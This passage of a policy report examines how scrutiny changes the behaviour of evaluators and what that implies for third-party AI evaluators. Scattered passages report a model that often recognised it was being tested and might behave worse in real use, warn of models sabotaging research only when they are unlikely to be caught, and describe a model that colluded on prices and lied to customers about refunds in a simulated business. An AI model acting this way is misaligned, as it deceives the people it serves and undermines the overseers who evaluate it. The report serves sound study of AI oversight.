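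The remaining patients may also die too rarely for the scores to be useful. In 2011, New York's death rate after angioplasty was 0.65 percent for patients who were not in shock, had stable circulation and had not had a heart attack in the previous day. A cardiologist who treats 150 such patients a year can expect about one death. A second death would double the ratio, so it would take many years to tell a poor cardiologist from an unlucky one. Klein gives this as the main reason reformers have failed to get high-risk patients excluded. New York had been excluding them for years, though, so he is wrong that nobody has tried it.

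Shahian and colleagues also argue that if a state can define a group of patients well enough to exclude them, it can usually add that definition to its formula instead and keep them in the score, as Massachusetts did with compassionate use. Hannan would reserve exclusion for rare conditions with a very high death rate, especially when the available data can't distinguish patients with some chance of living from those with almost none. Shock fits that description better than most conditions.

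New York has since gone much further, dropping all emergency angioplasties from the published results of individual cardiologists starting with the 2018–2021 report, according to *New York drops emergency PCI cases from physician-level reports* in Becker's Hospital Review. The change followed concerns, which critics had raised for decades, that doctors were avoiding high-risk patients and recording others as sicker than they were. The exclusion covers patients who had a heart attack or cardiac arrest in the 24 hours before the procedure, or who were in nonrefractory shock. Hospitals' published results still include these patients, so the public can see how a hospital's emergency patients fare but not which cardiologist treated them.

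## How have auditors, rating agencies and certifiers reacted to scrutiny?

Like AI evaluators, credit rating agencies, financial auditors, medical device certifiers and environmental auditors judge other people's work, so their reactions to scrutiny may be a better guide than those of surgeons, who treat patients. They also have options that surgeons lack. A rating agency can accept a risky client and give it a poor grade, and an auditor can charge a risky client more.

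Only the rating agencies face anything like a scorecard. They must publish how often borrowers in each grade later defaulted, and since 2010 they have been more exposed to lawsuits and penalties. Financial auditors in the United States and device certifiers in Europe answer mainly to inspectors. In an experiment in Gujarat, India, other engineers repeated some of the environmental auditors' measurements.

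### Default tables for credit ratings

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay. The scale runs from AAA down to D, which means the borrower has defaulted. Grades from AAA to BBB− are "investment grade", and lower grades are "speculative grade". The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires registered agencies to publish what happened to their ratings over one, three and ten years.

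Egan-Jones' *2025 Form NRSRO Annual Certification*, a filing by one of the smaller American agencies, shows what these tables look like. Each row starts with the number of ratings in one grade. The columns give the percentages that ended up in each grade, defaulted, were paid off or lost their rating for another reason. One table has 139 ratings in the A row, but only four in the AA row and one in the AAA row. A single default among the four would give AA a default rate of 25 percent, which would be little evidence of the agency's skill because, as with surgeons who do few operations, the sample is so small.

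The tables differ from surgical report cards because the agency makes its own prediction. If a company with a very low grade defaults, the agency can say it gave a warning. Because it can rate risky companies without hurting its record in the top grades, it has less reason to turn them away, but it has a reason to grade them too harshly.

Suppose a rating agency has 1,000 companies in a higher grade, each with a 0.3 percent chance of default, and 500 in a lower grade, each with a 1.2 percent chance. Another 50 companies are on the borderline, each with a 1 percent chance.

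| Where the agency puts the 50 borderline companies | Expected default rate, higher grade | Expected default rate, lower grade |
|---|---|---|
| Higher grade | 3.5 / 1,050 = 0.33% | 6 / 500 = 1.20% |
| Lower grade | 3 / 1,000 = 0.30% | 6.5 / 550 = 1.18% |

Moving the borderline companies down lowers the default rate in both grades, although the agency has learned nothing new and the same number of companies will default. The 50 companies will probably pay more to borrow. If the agency did this on a large scale, a careful reader could notice that too few companies in the lower grade were defaulting, but a default in a high grade is more likely to make the news.

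### What rating agencies did after 2010

Before the 2008 financial crisis, rating agencies gave high grades to many complex mortgage investments that later defaulted. Congress responded with the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010. Until then, investors who sued an agency had to show that it knew a rating was false or recklessly ignored whether it was accurate. Under the act, they need to show only that the agency knowingly or recklessly failed to conduct a reasonable investigation. The SEC can also suspend an agency's registration for a class of securities if it considers the agency's ratings in that class inaccurate.

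One provision of the Dodd-Frank Act made rating agencies liable as experts for ratings quoted in the documents that issuers file before selling bonds. Almost at once, the agencies refused to let issuers quote their ratings, and the market for asset-backed securities, which are bonds repaid from pools of loans, froze. The SEC then suspended the provision for those securities (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015, *Impact of the Dodd-Frank act on credit ratings*). All the agencies faced the same new liability, so issuers couldn't get around the refusal by switching to a competitor.

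For ordinary corporate bonds, the agencies' response was subtler. Dimitrov and colleagues studied 26,625 rating announcements between January 2006 and May 2012. They expected agencies to protect themselves by rating companies too low, because an agency may be sued over a good rating for a company that defaults but rarely over a bad rating for a company that survives.

After adjusting for profits, debt and similar factors, Dimitrov and colleagues found that a bond's odds of having a speculative grade were 1.19 times as high after the act as before it, and the odds of a false warning were 1.84 times as high. The study defines a false warning as a speculative-grade rating on a bond that did not default within a year. Without the adjustment, the average rating rose from about BB+ to about BBB−, and the share of false warnings fell from 44.8 to 39.2 percent, but companies' finances were also recovering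 from the crisis.

The two results overlap more than they appear to. Very few speculative-grade bonds default within a year, so almost every speculative rating counts as a false warning. Results were similar over a two-year period and when only ratings of B+ or below were counted, but defaults would still have been uncommon. Stricter grading also had no obvious errors to prevent, because no bond in the sample defaulted within a year of an investment-grade rating, before or after the act.

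Investors seem to have taken the agencies' warnings less seriously after the act. When an agency downgraded a bond, its price fell by an average of 1.02 percent before the act and 0.65 percent after it. The average fall in the company's share price shrank from 2.46 to 1.25 percent, although this change was only weakly significant. The bond market's reaction to upgrades stayed about the same. One would expect this pattern if agencies had begun to downgrade some companies mainly to protect themselves.

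The act covered every rating agency, so the study had no unaffected agencies for comparison. It instead compared industries by how much competition the two largest agencies, Moody's and S&P, faced from Fitch, the third large agency. Earlier research had found that Moody's and S&P guarded their reputations more carefully where Fitch was weaker. In the quarter of industries where Fitch was weakest, the odds of a speculative grade were 2.27 times as high after the act, and the odds of a false warning were 8.21 times as high. In the other industries, the act had no significant effect on grades.

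A more innocent explanation for some of this may be that agencies often change their ratings slowly, so in a quick recovery their grades may look too low compared with companies' latest accounts. Dimitrov and colleagues found no similar pattern around the 2001 recession in industries where Fitch was weak, which counts against this explanation. But the 2008 crisis was much deeper, and the agencies had just been badly wrong about mortgages, so they might have become more cautious even without the new law.

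Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam, in *Regulation, Asset Complexity, and the Informativeness of Credit Ratings*, also measured how market prices responded to rating changes, but found that ratings became more informative after Dodd-Frank, except for highly complex assets. Most corporate bonds are fairly simple, so the two studies seem to disagree about them. The exception matters for AI because a complex asset is the closest equivalent in finance to a hard case. If Jankowitsch and colleagues are right, pressure improved the agencies' judgments in all but the hardest cases.

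Stricter grades can also change what the rated companies do. *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk* (Arthur and Rabarison, 2021) reports that companies with low ratings borrowed and invested significantly less after Dodd-Frank than similar unrated companies. The low-rated companies would have suffered most from another downgrade. Some of the investments they gave up may have been bad, but a default table can't show whether they were.

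Rating agencies responded better to an earlier episode of scrutiny. Cheng and Neamtiu (2009), as summarized by Dimitrov and colleagues, found that agencies downgraded companies sooner and rated them more accurately after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The act only required the SEC to report to Congress on the agencies. But critics were attacking the agencies for missing Enron's collapse, and the threat of regulation may have been enough to make them work harder. Two episodes are too few to conclude that threats work better than penalties.

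None of this isolates the effect of the default tables. Dodd-Frank also required agencies to disclose how accurate their past ratings had been, but the SEC had not settled many of the details by April 2014, well after the period Dimitrov and colleagues studied. Their results are therefore evidence about lawsuits and penalties much more than about public scores.

### Financial auditors and their risky clients

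Companies pay the financial auditors who check their accounts. Sarbanes-Oxley put the auditors of American public companies under a private, nonprofit board that decides who may audit these companies, investigates auditors and sets fines. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which surveys such reforms, notes that three former SEC chairmen also wanted to require companies to change auditors regularly, but this did not become law.

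The board's inspectors go through the files of selected audits and publish the faults they find at each firm. Since 2017, audit firms have also had to name the partner who led each audit. These rules make auditors' work more visible, but they don't score auditors by how many of their clients later collapse. A firm can pass or fail an inspection whether its client is healthy or failing, because inspectors look at how carefully the firm did the audit.

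Inspection should therefore give auditors less reason to drop risky clients than an outcome score would. They still have some reason to do so, because inspectors often choose risky audits to examine and investors may sue the auditor when a company collapses. Auditors can also respond by doing more checks or raising their fees.

If large audit firms' client lists became safer after 2002, the reason could be a shortage of staff rather than fear of risk. The firms had more work than before, because Arthur Andersen's collapse left its clients looking for new auditors and the new law required extra work on companies' internal controls. A firm short of staff tends to drop its least profitable clients. These are often small and financially weak, so dropping them makes the firm's client list safer.

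To isolate the effect of caution, researchers would have to compare clients that were equally small and unprofitable but differed in risk. They would also have to follow the dropped clients to their next auditors and check whether the new audits were better or worse.

### Medical device certifiers in Europe

In the European Union, makers of medium- and high-risk medical devices need a certificate from a "notified body", a public or private organization that national authorities designate and monitor. The system lost much of its credibility after a French company, Poly Implant Prothèse, filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone that its notified body had approved. The implants harmed thousands of women. The European Commission's *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU)2017/745 on Medical Devices* (2025) lists weak oversight of notified bodies among the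 problems behind this and other scandals.

A regulation adopted in 2017 tightened that oversight and demanded better clinical evidence. It took effect in May 2021 and covered devices already on the market as well as new ones, so notified bodies had to apply the stricter rules to a large number of old products. The EU later postponed the deadlines for existing devices to December 2027 or December 2028, depending on their risk. In a December 2025 proposal, circulated by the Council of the European Union, the Commission attributed the risk of shortages to the stricter rules, the notified bodies' limited capacity and manufacturers' lack of preparation.

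Formal refusals are uncommon. By the end of February 2026, manufacturers had filed 31,902 applications under the regulation, and notified bodies had refused 989, or 3.1 percent, according to the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026). The share was 2.9 percent in March 2023. Some bodies changed how they counted in between, but there is no sign of a large increase.

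The survey also asked why the bodies had refused applications.

| Reason for refusal | Times reported |
|---|---|
| The device was outside the types that the body may certify | 156 |
| The application was incomplete | 131 |
| Other | 109 |
| The manufacturer had classified the product wrongly | 85 |
| The notified body lacked resources | 30 |
| The manufacturer had chosen the wrong procedure | 13 |

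Lack of resources made up only 6 percent of the 524 reasons. The clearest hint of caution is an explanation in the "other" group that the device fell outside the scope of insurance. But a notified body can also avoid difficult devices by never asking for permission to certify them, and then truthfully say that they are outside its scope.

These figures have large gaps. Even if every refusal had only one reason, the table would leave 465 of the 989 unexplained. The survey also excludes anything that happened before a manufacturer applied, so it would miss a notified body that discouraged a company on the phone or didn't reply to its emails. It began two years after the regulation took effect, so it can't show whether refusals had become more common.

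Delays affect many more manufacturers than refusals do. About two-thirds of applications led to a signed agreement within two months, but the assessment took much longer. Among notified bodies that had issued certificates covering both a company's quality system and a product, 51 percent reported an average time of 13 to 18 months, and another 41 percent reported longer. Manufacturers caused part of the delay. Only 14 of 52 notified bodies said more than half of the applications they received were complete.

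A shortage of certifiers probably explains much of the early delay, but the shortage has eased. The number of notified bodies designated under the regulation rose from 18 in 2020 to 52 in 2025, according to their association, Team-NB (2026). Growth in applications and certificates slowed in 2025. RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* reports that notified bodies reduced their staff because they had less work.

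If most notified bodies still need more than a year to issue a certificate when they have staff to spare, limited capacity will no longer be a good explanation for the delay. They might be checking more thoroughly, waiting for missing documents or putting off decisions that could get them into trouble. It is too early to tell, because many of the certificates issued in early 2026 came from agreements signed in 2024, when the bodies were busier.

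The Austrian National Public Health Institute also surveyed manufacturers. Of the 152 medical device makers that replied, only three had ever had an application refused under the regulation. They reported four refusals and blamed two on a lack of resources at the notified body. One company said several notified bodies had not answered it. Participation was voluntary, so the survey may not represent the industry.

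Many more companies, 73 of the 152, had themselves chosen to stop supplying at least one device to the EU since 2021. Of these, 46 said the product's revenue did not justify the cost of getting it approved again, and 37 mentioned low sales. Others were replacing or retiring old products, which they might have done anyway. Five of the 73 said the withdrawals affected devices for rare conditions or small markets.

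Among the 46 makers that gave a figure, the median fee paid to the notified body for a first product certificate was €50,000, and the median total cost was €100,000. A large company can spread this cost over many sales, but a small one may give up on a useful device that sells only a few hundred units a year. The survey has no comparable figures from before the regulation, so it can't show how much fees rose or whether notified bodies charged more for risky devices.

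There is too little data on novel devices to show whether certifiers avoided them. The manufacturers' certificates covered 49,671 devices, of which 3,121 were new to the EU market. Only 16 were novel in the stricter sense that neither the device nor anything similar had much of a safety record. But most of the certificates were for existing products, and nobody counted how many novel devices companies had tried to get certified or had decided to sell elsewhere first.

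### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that scrutiny can improve evaluators' work comes from an experiment on factory pollution. Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat have had to hire an auditor to measure their pollution each year and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The fee was often less than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors were probably inventing their figures.

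Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system at 473 plants. They assigned about half of the plants at random to the new system, which had four parts:

- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), compared with the 24,000 rupees that plants under the old system reported paying.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
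- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The engineers also checked some plants still using the old system to see how honest the auditors' reports were. The auditors had reported that 93 percent of these plants met the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), with 73 percent just below it. The engineers found that 59 percent were over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit.

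Under the new system, false reports of this kind fell by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the change wasn't simply due to better auditors replacing worse ones. Some dishonesty remained, as auditors under the new system still put 39 percent of particulate readings just below the limit, while the engineers found only 14 percent there.

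Plants under the new system also became cleaner, with average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the comparison group about six months after the last audits. Part of that gap comes from a few extremely dirty comparison plants, and limiting the influence of the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The dirtiest plants improved most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

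Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. When the accuracy bonus began, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the earlier trend. This suggests that the bonus helped, though something else could have changed at the same time.

The auditors couldn't pick which plants they audited, so the experiment can't show whether they would have picked the cleanest. But they could choose whether to join, and in both years more volunteered than the researchers needed. The number of audit firms working under the new system rose from 18 in the first year to 27 in the second, when accuracy began to affect their pay. Some had been too busy to join at first, and the fee was high, but the re-checks evidently didn't deter them.

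The auditors also had little reason to fear a dirty plant, because they were scored on the accuracy of their reports. An auditor who found terrible pollution and reported it correctly would get full marks. A surgeon's score, by contrast, depends on whether patients survive, so correctly predicting a death doesn't improve it.

### Four ways to respond

Evaluators under pressure can refuse clients, give stricter verdicts, charge more or do better work. The evidence differs for each group.

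| | Rating agencies after 2010 | Notified bodies in the EU | Auditors in Gujarat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure | Lawsuits and penalties | Closer oversight and stricter rules | Re-checks and accuracy pay |
| Refusing clients | Refused to let issuers quote ratings in bond filings | Few formal refusals, but no figures from before the change | Could not choose plants |
| Stricter verdicts | Yes, for corporate bonds | Required by the new rules | Yes, and mostly justified |
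| Higher fees | Not measured | High, but no earlier figures | Set by the researchers at almost twice the usual price |
| Better work | Studies disagree | Not measured | Yes |

Moody's and S&P rate almost every corporate bond issue. Rating agencies had little reason to refuse ordinary corporate clients, because they could protect themselves with a lower grade and still collect a fee. An AI evaluator that can only pass or fail a system doesn't have this option. If it could grade systems by risk, it might accept more hard cases, but it would also be tempted to grade too many of them as dangerous.

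Scrutiny can make evaluators stricter by frightening them or by improving their work. Both the rating agencies and the Gujarat auditors became harsher. We know the Gujarat auditors were mostly right because other engineers measured the same chimneys and drains. Nobody could measure a bond's true risk directly, so Dimitrov and colleagues inferred it from companies' accounts and later defaults. If AI evaluators failed more systems after a scorecard appeared, the failure rate alone wouldn't show whether they had become more careful or more frightened.

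Higher fees can make hard cases worth taking. Suppose a system has a 10 percent chance of causing an incident that would cost its evaluator $500,000 in lost business. An extra $50,000 would cover the expected loss, and a large developer might pay it. A small company might not be able to, and would drop the product or, if the law allowed, release it without an assessment. The evaluator's records would then include no refusal, just as the notified bodies' records don't include the devices that manufacturers withdrew because approval cost too much.

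## Would AI evaluators face the same pressure?

AI evaluators could probably refuse hard cases more easily than surgeons can, and a bad outcome could hurt evaluators more than it hurts surgeons. But the largest developers choose their own evaluators and control access to their models, so evaluators currently have stronger reasons to keep these clients happy than to turn them away.

### Who evaluates AI now

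Nobody seems to keep a count of AI evaluators. Four business groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" in a 2025 letter quoted in the California Assembly committee's analysis. They had a reason to say this because they were opposing an auditing bill, but the same few names do keep coming up for the most capable models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 4.6 names two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and two private ones, Apollo Research and Andon Labs.

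Another is METR, a nonprofit that has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. METR is funded by donations and takes no money from AI companies, though it accepts large amounts of free model use from them. Most evaluators disclose much less about their finances. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 0 to 2 on how fully they covered various topics. The average was 0.35 for the evaluators' access to the model and 0.15 for how the developer had chosen and paid them. All seven reports by outside evaluators scored zero on choice and payment.

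Developers also decide how much evaluators see. Apollo Research (2026) notes that several companies have voluntarily let outsiders test models before release. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), companies usually grant such access through individual contracts that the public rarely sees, and they can strongly influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the evaluator publishes. Many of the paper's writers work for evaluators or groups that promote auditing, so they have both a stake in the subject and firsthand knowledge of it.

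AI evaluators' work is often rushed. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen's compilation of published statements, lists three weeks for METR's evaluation of GPT-5 in 2025 and eight days for the biosecurity group SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The UK institute tested Claude Opus 4.6 for three working days. The evaluators were testing for different things, so these figures don't show a trend.

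New York City has a more ordinary commercial market for audits of hiring algorithms. Since July 2023, employers there that use algorithms to help choose whom to hire have had to get an independent audit for racial and sex bias. *Local Law 144 statistics*, a page by the vendor AI Audits USA, cites a 2025 academic study in which three firms had produced more than half of the published audits.

### Has an evaluator ever turned a system away?

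There appears to be no documented case of an AI evaluator refusing a client to protect its record. That is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because a refusal would usually stay secret. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) says that only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are working on, and they refer to it by a code name. If an evaluator with similar rules declined to evaluate a model, few people would hear of it.

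The closest public example is Apollo's decision not to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo received one early version on January 24, 2026 and another two days later. Its preliminary tests found no flagrant misbehavior, but the model often mentioned that it was being tested, so it might have behaved worse in real use. Apollo expected better experiments to take a long time to develop, and it stopped testing. In a summary that Apollo helped write, Anthropic told readers not to treat the testing as evidence for or against the model's alignment, meaning how well its behavior matches what its developers intend.

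Apollo had no score to protect, and it gave a good reason for stopping. Anthropic released the model anyway. On an outcome scorecard, stopping would not have lowered Apollo's score, even if the model had later caused a disaster. An evaluator that only wanted to protect its score could have given the same explanation.

The UK institute tested the same model and did report findings, with a list of limitations. It saw no attempts to sabotage AI safety research. In its tests, the model mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3 percent of interactions, but when asked which of two conversations was a test, it was right 80 percent of the time. Competent evaluators can evidently disagree about whether the evidence is enough for a verdict, so it is hard to infer a bad motive when an evaluator declines to give one.

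In New York City, clients rather than auditors kept audit results from being published. *Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024), which drew on interviews with auditors and other experts, found only about 20 published audits in a city with some 200,000 employers, though nobody knows how many of those employers use hiring algorithms. Some auditors had finished audits that their clients then chose not to publish. Some firms helped employers prepare for an audit but refused to act as the auditor because they thought an auditor shouldn't advise its clients, not because of how risky the client was.

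Auditors can narrow an audit's scope more easily than they can refuse the audit, and the rules allow them to. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that New York City's rules let auditors decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, according to *New York City Delays Enforcement Date for AEDT Law*, a summary of the final rules by the law firm Crowell.

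Groves reproduces an audit for the broadcaster NBC that shows how much this can matter. The audit compared how often a hiring tool gave high scores to applicants of different races. The lowest ratio, 0.85, was for Native American applicants, who were less than 1 percent of the total. The auditor reported this result but could have left it out, even though the group's 29,612 people were more than enough for a reliable figure.

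A narrow audit can also be the auditor's own choice. The Markup's *Can auditing eliminate bias from algorithms* (2021) describes an audit of the hiring company HireVue by ORCAA, a firm run by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. ORCAA looked at how the algorithms affected people and did not examine the code or training data. HireVue said it hadn't limited the auditors' access, and O'Neil said she could not comment. Studying the effects may have been the best use of ORCAA's time, but someone who read only that HireVue had passed an audit might have assumed that it covered the code.

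### How the two jobs compare

The table sets AI evaluators beside the heart surgeons whom New York scored.

| | Heart surgeons | AI evaluators | Basis for the AI column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom to refuse | Can decline planned operations | No duty to accept in the laws described earlier | Documented |
| Who learns of a refusal | The patient and the referring doctor | Often only the developer and a few staff | Inference from confidentiality rules |
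| Data for predicting risk | Thousands of similar past patients | Little or none for novel systems | Documented |
| Worst result of one case | One death among hundreds of operations | A disaster that could close the evaluator | Inference |
| Dependence on one client | Very little | Heavy, for evaluators of the most capable models | Inference from the small number of large developers |
| Who chooses | Patients and referring doctors | Usually the developer or employer | Documented |

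The first four rows suggest that avoidance could be worse in AI than in surgery. The laws make companies responsible for getting an audit. New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection told auditors in a presentation that employers and employment agencies must complete the audit (DCWP, 2023). An auditor that dislikes a job can turn it down and leave the employer to find someone else. That is usually easy in New York because, as JD Supra's *NYC Local Law 144* notes, the law bars auditors with certain ties to the employer or vendor but doesn't require any expertise.

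A surgeon who takes an unusually sick patient can look up how similar patients have done, but an honest evaluator of a novel AI system may be unable to estimate the risk at all. The UK institute warned that its tests could miss a model that sabotages research very rarely, or only when it is confident nobody will catch it.

The most serious harms also threaten the evaluator's survival. Suppose each assessment of a leading model carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of being followed by a disaster that closes the evaluator. At 20 assessments a year, the evaluator would have an 18 percent chance of closing within ten years. Insurance could spread some of this risk, but Brundage and colleagues report that insurers have been asking governments to let them exclude AI risks from their policies. An evaluator that couldn't insure a job would have a respectable reason to refuse it, as some European device certifiers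 did.

### Why leniency may be the greater danger

Evaluators of the most capable models have few potential clients. If METR fell out with two or three large developers, it would lose early access to many of the systems it exists to study. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 2026 evaluations of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol that METR did in partnership with the developers. Such work brings an evaluator attention, donations and good researchers. An evaluator that turned down the most advanced models to protect its score would give up most of these benefits.

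According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), developers decide who gets access and in what form. Researchers who depend on companies' infrastructure therefore have reason to avoid findings that might lose them future access, even if nobody tells them to. The paper takes this point from earlier research on academics who rely on the technology industry and doesn't measure how often evaluators soften their findings.

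When the developer also pays, the evaluator has even more reason to be lenient. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) finds clear cases in other fields of auditors being compromised because the companies they audit select, pay or employ them. The strongest evidence comes from Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported dirty plants as clean. Nobody has run a similar check on AI evaluators.

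A developer can also benefit from trying several evaluators, even if all of them are honest. Suppose each evaluator has a 10 percent chance of approving a dangerous system, and their mistakes are independent. A developer that can try five evaluators and hide the failures has a 41 percent chance of getting at least one approval. Real evaluators tend to miss the same things, so the true figure would be lower, but hidden retries would still help the developer.

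Policymakers and developers know about this problem but haven't agreed on a solution. According to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, Anthropic's 2026 proposal includes safeguards against shopping for lenient evaluators, while OpenAI's would let developers hire their own auditors. Fathom, which promotes a competing plan based on licensed evaluators, calls OpenAI's version the weakest.

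Policymakers have good reason to worry more about leniency than about avoidance. A false refusal may only delay a product until another evaluator takes it, or leave it on sale without a certificate. A false approval can harm people who had no say in the decision, and it encourages hospitals, insurers and others to rely on a dangerous system. If evaluators start out too lenient, a scorecard that makes them more cautious could bring them closer to the right level of caution, which might justify some extra refusals.

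Contrary to this argument, leniency and avoidance don't cancel out, because they affect different clients. Suppose a start-up and a large developer each bring an evaluator an equally risky system, and approving either one would cost the evaluator an expected $50,000 in future business. The evaluator would refuse the start-up, which would bring in only $40,000, but approve the system from the large developer, which brings in $2 million a year. The approved system would probably reach far more people.

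A scorecard can also reward an evaluator for the clients it attracts. In the AlgorithmWatch interview *Lawmakers should provide rule-based descriptions*, O'Neil said that her clients tend to have good, thoughtful algorithms, and that the makers of the really destructive ones would never hire her. If she is right, a strict auditor would get a safe client list without refusing anyone, and a lenient one would attract the rest. Their scores would exaggerate the difference in their quality. Compulsory audits would reduce this effect only if developers couldn't choose the auditor.

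### Who would be turned away?

No study has measured which developers would lose access, so this paragraph is inference. Start-ups seem the most likely to lose it, because they bring in little money, have no track record and may have less paperwork for an evaluator to check. A refusal would also hurt them more, because a hospital may buy an uncertified product from a famous company but not from an unknown one.

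Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall copies that people already have. An evaluator that approved the original might therefore have incidents involving altered versions counted on its record. But it could study the model without the developer's permission, so it wouldn't have to worry about losing access.

An unusual agent can be hard to assess even when it runs on a familiar model. According to Fathom, OpenAI's advice to evaluators stresses that what a model can do depends on the tools, memory and budget people give it. An agent that trades electricity for a factory might use the same model as a hundred approved chatbots, but an evaluator would have almost no similar products to compare it with.

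Evaluators would probably still take on the most capable systems, because the work brings prestige and the developers are valuable clients. But these systems may be getting harder to test. When the UK institute had models compare pairs of conversations, Claude Opus 4.6 identified the test 80 percent of the time, compared with 72 and 62 percent for two earlier Claude models. If evaluators were severely penalized for a false approval, some might follow Apollo's example and give no verdict on models that can recognize a test.

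Developers outside the richest countries could struggle to find an evaluator who understands their users. Adan and colleagues describe a 2025 international exercise in which Kenya's AI safety institute designed tests for fraud and phishing and translated and annotated data in Kiswahili. Britain and Singapore led the exercise, and there is no record of Kenya running the models itself. A company with a Kiswahili medical assistant may therefore struggle to find an evaluator who knows the language and can run the full assessment. A foreign evaluator might be right to decline the work, but the company would still have no evaluator.

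### How many approvals would a fair comparison take?

Serious incidents are rare, so luck can easily hide the difference between a good evaluator and a poor one. As an invented example, suppose that 2 percent of a good evaluator's approvals lead to a serious incident, compared with 4 percent of a poor one's. Both take similar cases, so neither has an advantage from case mix. This is how often each would have a given number of incidents after 50 approvals:

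| Incidents after 50 approvals | Good evaluator | Poor evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 13% |
| One | 37% | 27% |
| Two | 19% | 28% |
| Three or more | 8% | 32% |

If the public compared one good evaluator with one poor one, the good one would have the worse record 18 percent of the time, and the two would tie 21 percent of the time. If half of all evaluators were poor, about a quarter of those with clean records would be poor.

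A standard formula gives the number of approvals needed from each evaluator to tell them apart:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two incident rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference between two equally good evaluators to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference if the true rates are p₁ and p₂. With rates of 2 and 4 percent, each evaluator would need about 1,100 approvals. At 50 approvals a year, that would take 22 years, and by then the evaluator's staff and methods, and the systems themselves, would have changed.

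For rarer harms, comparing evaluators becomes impractical. Distinguishing a rate of 0.2 percent from one of 0.4 percent would take about 11,700 approvals per evaluator. A scorecard could more easily expose a very bad evaluator. Distinguishing a rate of 10 percent from one of 2 percent would take about 135 approvals each, though some evaluators are unlikely to reach even that many in several years.

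Surgery has the same problem even with much larger numbers. New York required 200 operations before naming a surgeon. Over that many operations, an average surgeon would average about 4.4 deaths, and a surgeon with twice the risk would average 8.8. If the state flagged a surgeon only for a number of deaths that an average surgeon would reach less than 2.5 percent of the time, the threshold would be ten deaths. The surgeon with twice the risk would reach it only about 39 percent of the time.

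AI incidents may also come in clusters. If 30 of an evaluator's 50 approvals are for products built on the same model, one flaw in that model could cause incidents in many of them. The evaluator would look terrible because of one mistake, or excellent because the model happened to be safe. The public can learn much less from these 50 approvals than from 50 independent ones.

Small numbers also make it more tempting to refuse cases. In the example, a poor evaluator that halved its incident rate would raise its chance of a clean record from 13 to 36 percent. Without improving, it could get the same 36 percent by approving 25 systems instead of 50.

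### Late harms, updates and shared blame

New York's bypass figures counted deaths in the hospital, which usually came soon after the operation. An AI system might run for years before it causes serious harm, so a scorecard that divides incidents by approvals would favor evaluators whose approvals are recent. Suppose every approved system has a 2 percent chance of an incident in each year of use. An evaluator that approved 100 systems three years ago can expect about six incidents by now, while an equally good evaluator that approved 100 systems six months ago can expect one. Counting incidents per year of use would correct this only if the risk stayed about the same from year to year.

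The system an evaluator tests often differs from the one people later use, because developers keep changing their systems. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as developers adjust the model or the software around it and people use it in new ways. Evaluators may not even test the version that is released. Apollo and the UK institute both tested early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, although the institute later confirmed that its findings appeared to hold for the final one.

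METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) argues that for risks from misaligned AI, periodically assessing a whole company is much more promising than assessing a single model at release. Periodic assessments may be better at finding danger, but they would be harder to score. If an evaluator reviewed a company in March and one of its agents caused harm in August after two updates, we might not know whether the March review had been wrong.

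The businesses that use a system can also change how it behaves. Andon Labs had Claude Opus 4.6 run a simulated vending machine business and told it to do whatever it took to maximize profits. The model colluded with competitors on prices and lied to customers about refunds. Anthropic wasn't certain how much the instructions had contributed, but it warned developers to be careful about telling the model to pursue only one narrow goal.

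If a real shop gave an approved agent the same instructions and it cheated shoppers, the shop, the developer and the evaluator could each blame the others. The scorecard's publisher would need a rule for which incidents count against the evaluator. If every incident counted, evaluators would have a reason to avoid systems that developers' customers can easily adapt. If only incidents within the assessment's scope counted, evaluators would have a reason to make that scope as narrow as their clients would accept.

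## How could evaluators be scored without punishing hard cases?

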